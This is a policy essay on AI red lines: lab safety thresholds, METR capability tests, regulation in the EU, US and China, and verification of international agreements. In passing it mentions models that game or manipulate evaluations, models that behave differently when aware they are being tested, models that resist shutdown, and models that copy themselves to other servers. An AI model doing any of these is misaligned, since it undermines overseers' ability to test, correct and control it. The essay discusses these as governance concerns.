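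OpenAI removed its line on persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through its other rules for models and users. The same version allows OpenAI to adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This clause leaves the threshold unchanged but can reduce the safeguards required when a model crosses it.

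The companies' reasons seem reasonable. Anthropic cited ambiguous thresholds and competitors who weren't slowing down. Critics answer that the companies changed the thresholds just as the models reached them, and the timing is consistent with this. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose tests could no longer rule out the next level, in the same month that it gave up its commitment to pause.

But the dates would look the same if Anthropic were right. A company finds out that a threshold is ambiguous when a model gets close enough for the ambiguity to matter, so both honest and convenient corrections would tend to come then. The competitive argument is easier to judge, because it gives a reason not to stop but no reason to think the line was in the wrong place.

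A better check would be for companies to apply both the old and new policies to the first few models after a revision and publish both verdicts. If the verdicts differ, outsiders can see exactly what the revision allowed. The main drawback for the company is embarrassment, since it would sometimes have to announce that its previous policy would have stopped a release.

Adding lines is less suspicious than removing them. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, requires companies to define at least one level of risk that their model hasn't reached. A company whose model reaches its top level must therefore add a higher one. The new level serves as a warning of further risk, provided the company still does what it promised at the lower levels.

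### Carrying a line over to a new test

Testers have several ways to keep results comparable, and each has a price.

Keeping questions secret helps keep them out of training data. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and when METR tests a downloadable model, it has to find a hosting company that won't retain the prompts. But secrecy conflicts with the campaigners' wish for a rule that any outsider can check. A developer that disputes a result can't inspect the questions, and fewer people can spot scoring errors.

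A tester can also number each version of a test and report that number with every score. METR does this, and still publishes the old estimates next to the new ones. A treaty could then set its line at a five-hour time horizon on version 1.0, and nobody could dispute which tasks that covered. However, METR has version 1.0 horizons only for models released up to November 2025, so the treaty would have no readings for later models. To get them, someone would have to pay to keep running the old test long after it had stopped distinguishing between frontier models.

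Versions of the statistical method are much easier to maintain, if the tester keeps the raw results. METR could apply its March correction to old runs without repeating them. Because it publishes those results, outsiders can try other methods. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed more than 65,000 of METR's runs from the two suites.

When the tasks change, testers can link the old and new versions of a test through questions that appear in both. Suppose a red line is set at a score of 60% on the old test. The new test has 100 questions, including 40 from the old test that are typical of its difficulty. If models that solve 60% of the shared questions solve only a third of the 60 new ones, a model exactly at the old line would solve 24 shared questions and 20 new ones. The equivalent line on the new test is therefore 44%.

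This works only if the shared questions are still as hard as they were. If newer models have memorised some of them, a fairly weak model can solve 60% of the shared set while doing badly on the new questions. Testers would conclude that the new questions are harder than they are, set the line too low and get false alarms. The shared questions therefore have to stay secret for longer than any others.

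METR's two suites share 102 unaltered tasks, which should be enough to try to link their scores. The link would be weakest for the most capable models, because the old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

Measuring tasks by human working time doesn't avoid the problem. The unit is the same on any suite, but tasks that take people equally long aren't equally hard for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from its human time and the results of every model that attempted it. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole, but only weakly for tasks of two to 30 minutes, so a jump in time horizon within that range doesn't mean the same as a jump elsewhere.

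Scores can also be linked across many different tests. Epoch AI combines results from a range of benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, so a model can be scored without taking every test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The index remains useful when any one benchmark saturates, but it measures general capability. Nobody has worked out what score would correspond to being able to help with a biological weapon, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in that ability.

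The most direct method is to run old models on the new test. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models that had estimates on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Each evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check runs for cheating. A regulator relying on this method would have to require developers to keep retired models available to testers.

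METR carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time for the combined series since 2019 is still 196 days, but the revision shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. The forecast date for models reaching a red line would therefore be earlier, mainly because METR changed its tasks.

A regulator can at least convert the five-hour limit by using models measured on both suites. Opus 4.5's estimate rose by 11%, so five hours on the old suite corresponds to about 5 hours 30 minutes on the new one, and the model stays just below the limit. Using GPT-5 instead gives a limit of about 7 hours 45 minutes. Opus 4.5 is the better guide because it was much closer to the limit, but with intervals this wide the converted figure is still rough. The regulator would also have to explain to the public why the number in the rule had to rise to keep the limit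 equally strict.

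## Can different governments apply the same list?

A regulator can convert its own limit to a new test and explain the change to the public. But governments sharing a list must all accept the same number for that limit, and so far hardly any have put a number for a dangerous capability into law.

### What the laws limit

The EU AI Act treats uses and models separately. Its prohibited practices, in force since February 2025, are nearly all uses, such as social scoring, scraping facial images to build recognition databases, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Authorities enforce these prohibitions by investigating what companies and agencies do. Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026. These bans concern outputs, so a tester can check for violations by prompting a system, although in many countries producing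 child sexual abuse material is a crime even for a tester.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice gives more detail and covers risks such as weapons and loss of control, but each provider defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code binds only the companies that signed it. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend it to all other providers.

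California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but doesn't forbid any capability. Large developers must publish a safety framework with thresholds they choose themselves, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Auditors can catch a company that ignores its own threshold, but a company with a lax threshold would presumably pass.

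The US federal government has no equivalent law. It has mostly relied on voluntary schemes and has occasionally improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Nobody could have predicted either decision from a published threshold.

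China has numerical pass marks for the content that AI models generate. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services forbid certain content and require security assessments. A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out the tests. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. The content categories range from inciting subversion to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary and has no comparable pass mark for them.

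| Rules | What they limit | Who sets the threshold | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Uses | Lawmakers, in words | Authorities investigate conduct |
| EU bans from 2 December 2026 | Outputs | Lawmakers, in words | Authorities can prompt the system |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable models | Capabilities, through risk tiers | Each provider | The provider; the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation |
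| California, New York and Illinois | Capabilities, indirectly, through companies' published plans | Each developer | The developer; in Illinois, auditors check compliance from 2028 |
| China, public generative AI services | Outputs | State bodies, with numbers | The provider or a firm it hires; the regulator reviews the result |

The Chinese pass marks come closest to a fixed test, but a red line on weapons couldn't use them unchanged. A model may answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be a very weak safeguard if the answers were about making a virus.

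### One model in Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. That is five times the EU's compute threshold and half of California's. The company has to test for this danger in the EU unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, while California's SB 53 doesn't apply to the model.

Now suppose the company trains a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so both laws apply. Under the company's published framework, a model crosses the threshold only when the company is 95% sure that it doubles a novice's success. In a large trial, the successor multiplies success by 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.8. The model clearly helps novices, but the company isn't 95% sure that it doubles their success, so the company releases it.

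California would have little reason to object, because the company published a threshold and kept to it. The EU's AI Office could still object, because EU law requires the company to assess and reduce the risk, and the company's own tiers are only evidence of how it manages that risk. The Office can evaluate the model itself, demand stronger safeguards or, ultimately, have the model withdrawn. The same trial could therefore lead to a lawful release in California and an order to restrict the model in the EU.

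The verdicts could also differ the other way round. A more cautious company might promise in its framework to hold back any model that raises novices' success by more than 20%. If it released the same model behind strong filters, the AI Office might accept the filters as adequate, but California could fine the company for breaking its promise. SB 53 makes promises enforceable, which is valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

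### What twenty other jurisdictions have banned

Most governments have to regulate models that companies build elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched official texts up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents, from binding laws to strategies and unpassed bills. They recorded each provision separately, along with who must obey it and what happens if they don't. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

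The rules contain 127 prohibitions. Ninety limit a use, 24 limit a capability, and 13 limit an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of intent. About half of the limits on use are binding law, compared with a fifth of the limits on capability. Nineteen of the 24 limits on capability come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India.

The fewest prohibitions address the risks that most worry red-line campaigners. Only one bans help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capability. The prohibitions are concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where lawmakers could build on existing criminal law or online-safety rules. The six domains on which the Global Call's workshops converged cover only 43% of the prohibitions. The seven from the Athens Roundtable cover 54%, mainly because they include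 human rights.

Loss of control has more entries, but they have little in common. An Emirati ethics text rules out systems that hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code bars a company from proceeding when the risk is unacceptable. A model that copied itself to another server on a person's instruction, without deceiving anyone, might break only the New South Wales rule.

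None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability threshold. More than half don't mention who would notice a breach. This omission is most common among the strictest bans, with 27 of the 39 absolute ones naming no means of detection. Uplift testing, the most direct check on whether a model helps with weapons, appears in only two of 136 provisions on evaluation. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these rules fit poorly with an international debate centred on capabilities, which inspectors can test before release.

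The mapping excludes American and Chinese law, company commitments, and anything to do with defence or national security, which may include some rules on weapons. The researchers chose the jurisdictions partly by the languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. One of them works for The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call, although the result does little to help that campaign. The pattern may arise simply because a country without a frontier developer can't inspect a model during training but can prosecute someone who uses one to make abuse images.

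That doesn't explain much, because the American states that have frontier developers, or large markets for them, haven't written capability limits either. Negotiators who wanted a common threshold for biological uplift would find almost no national law to harmonise. They would have to start from company policies or write a new threshold.

### Why governments can't easily share tests

Even two governments with identical laws would have trouble running the same weapons test. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to focus on the steps where attackers usually fail, so anyone who reads the questions learns which steps matter. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a fine line in some areas between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. It proposes sharing mostly techniques that improve safety much more than capability.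 A method for checking whether a model resists shutdown seems easier to share on those terms than a set of virology problems.

Governments could keep the questions secret and exchange only scores. But then each would have to trust that the other asked hard questions, tried hard to get answers, and reported the results honestly. The joint exercises by national testing institutes avoided much of this problem by using downloadable models and fairly harmless tasks.

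Foreign testers often can't get access to the models that matter most, and government testers often have no right to it. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute examines only models that companies choose to submit. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the mapping with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. Independent evaluators also report that their access is inconsistent and often lasts days instead of weeks. The American order of June 2026 applied to customers, but a similar one could presumably cut off a foreign institute halfway through a test.

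National-security exemptions remove another set of systems. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found similar exclusions elsewhere. A government could therefore accept a red line on cyberattacks for every commercial model while its intelligence agency used an unrestricted version of one. Other parties to an agreement would have good reason to care most about the unrestricted version.

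Rival governments also have to trust the results of inspections. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Inspectors can't measure anything comparable in a model's files to learn what the model will do, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). They have to run the model, which brings back the earlier problems of elicitation and evaluation awareness, and the host may not want them to succeed.

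Better inspection can also make an agreement harder to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections were also opportunities to spy. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a scientific calculation, much like the choice of who bears the burden of proof for a red line. The treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

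### Agreements that don't depend on trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on early-warning indicators. They would slow or stop specified development steps when these indicators showed danger approaching faster than safeguards. Her examples include a fast-growing share of AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing power. These are yellow lines tied to an agreed response. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough to outweigh the benefits.

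That condition can be written down. Let *G* be what a government gains by secretly crossing a line without getting caught, *C* what it loses if others catch it, and *d* the chance that they do. Cheating has a negative expected value when:

*d* × *C* > (1 − *d*) × *G*, or *d* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

With invented values of 10 for the gain and 30 for the loss, inspectors need to catch more than 25% of violations. If the gain rises to 270, they need to catch more than 90%. Modest inspection could therefore protect an agreement about small advantages, but not one about an advantage that either side thinks would decide the contest. *Proving the Negative* similarly concludes that the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected its lead to become permanent.

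Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security in November, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Whether this is right depends on which game the two countries are playing. If each does better by racing whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint is worthless without enforcement. If each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, because a race might end in disaster for both, each needs only enough assurance that the other will hold back. Wagman's argument assumes the second game. A government that doubts a race would end in disaster, or expects to win before it does, will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

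Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This shifts the focus from a model's abilities to the developer's process. An auditor can check whether a company ran a required test before release much more easily than whether the model could help a terrorist. A company could still follow every step and produce a dangerous model, so the rules would need to require good tests.

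Computing power is probably the easiest thing for rivals to monitor, because data centres and their power supplies are large and visible. An agreement could also require operators to hand over logs. *Proving the Negative* examines a deal in which both countries declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Special hardware might also confirm how chips were used without revealing the training method. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to let states and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets.

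A declared training run gives warning of a powerful model but doesn't show which red lines the model crosses. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens and one that its developer trained to design them could take the same amount of computing to train. A better harness can also raise a model's abilities without a new training run. Compute limits are therefore useful for deciding which models to inspect, but they are a poor substitute for inspection.

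Governments could also do without a joint agreement for now. The Carnegie essay describes binding US–Chinese commitments as probably out of reach and recommends parallel tracks, in which each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures in case they need them later. Parallel tracks don't require inspectors, but each country would be free to decide that its own model hasn't crossed a red line.

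### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's end-of-2026 deadline for agreeing on red lines. In November, the UN Secretary-General appealed only for talks to begin, and the Paris Call contains no shared limits.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is unlikely to set the limits soon. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and planned meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its mandate excludes military AI, and its meetings lead to a summary of the discussion instead of binding rules. The G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 was the first multilateral text to single out the most advanced systems by capability, according to Schwab and colleagues, but the resulting code of conduct is voluntary.

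The talks between Washington and Beijing matter more for frontier models, since companies in those two countries build most of them. After a summit in September, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If it happens, that exchange would be a real step towards comparable tests, but still far from a common threshold.

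The incident channel might produce a shared line sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both triggers are much easier to recognise than a doubling of novice uplift, although they apply only after an incident has happened. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

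The United States doesn't meet Triolo's first condition at the federal level, because the bills in Congress that would require incident reports haven't become law. Their prospects improved after the November elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win large majorities in both parties. He expects stronger rules to be much harder to pass, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.
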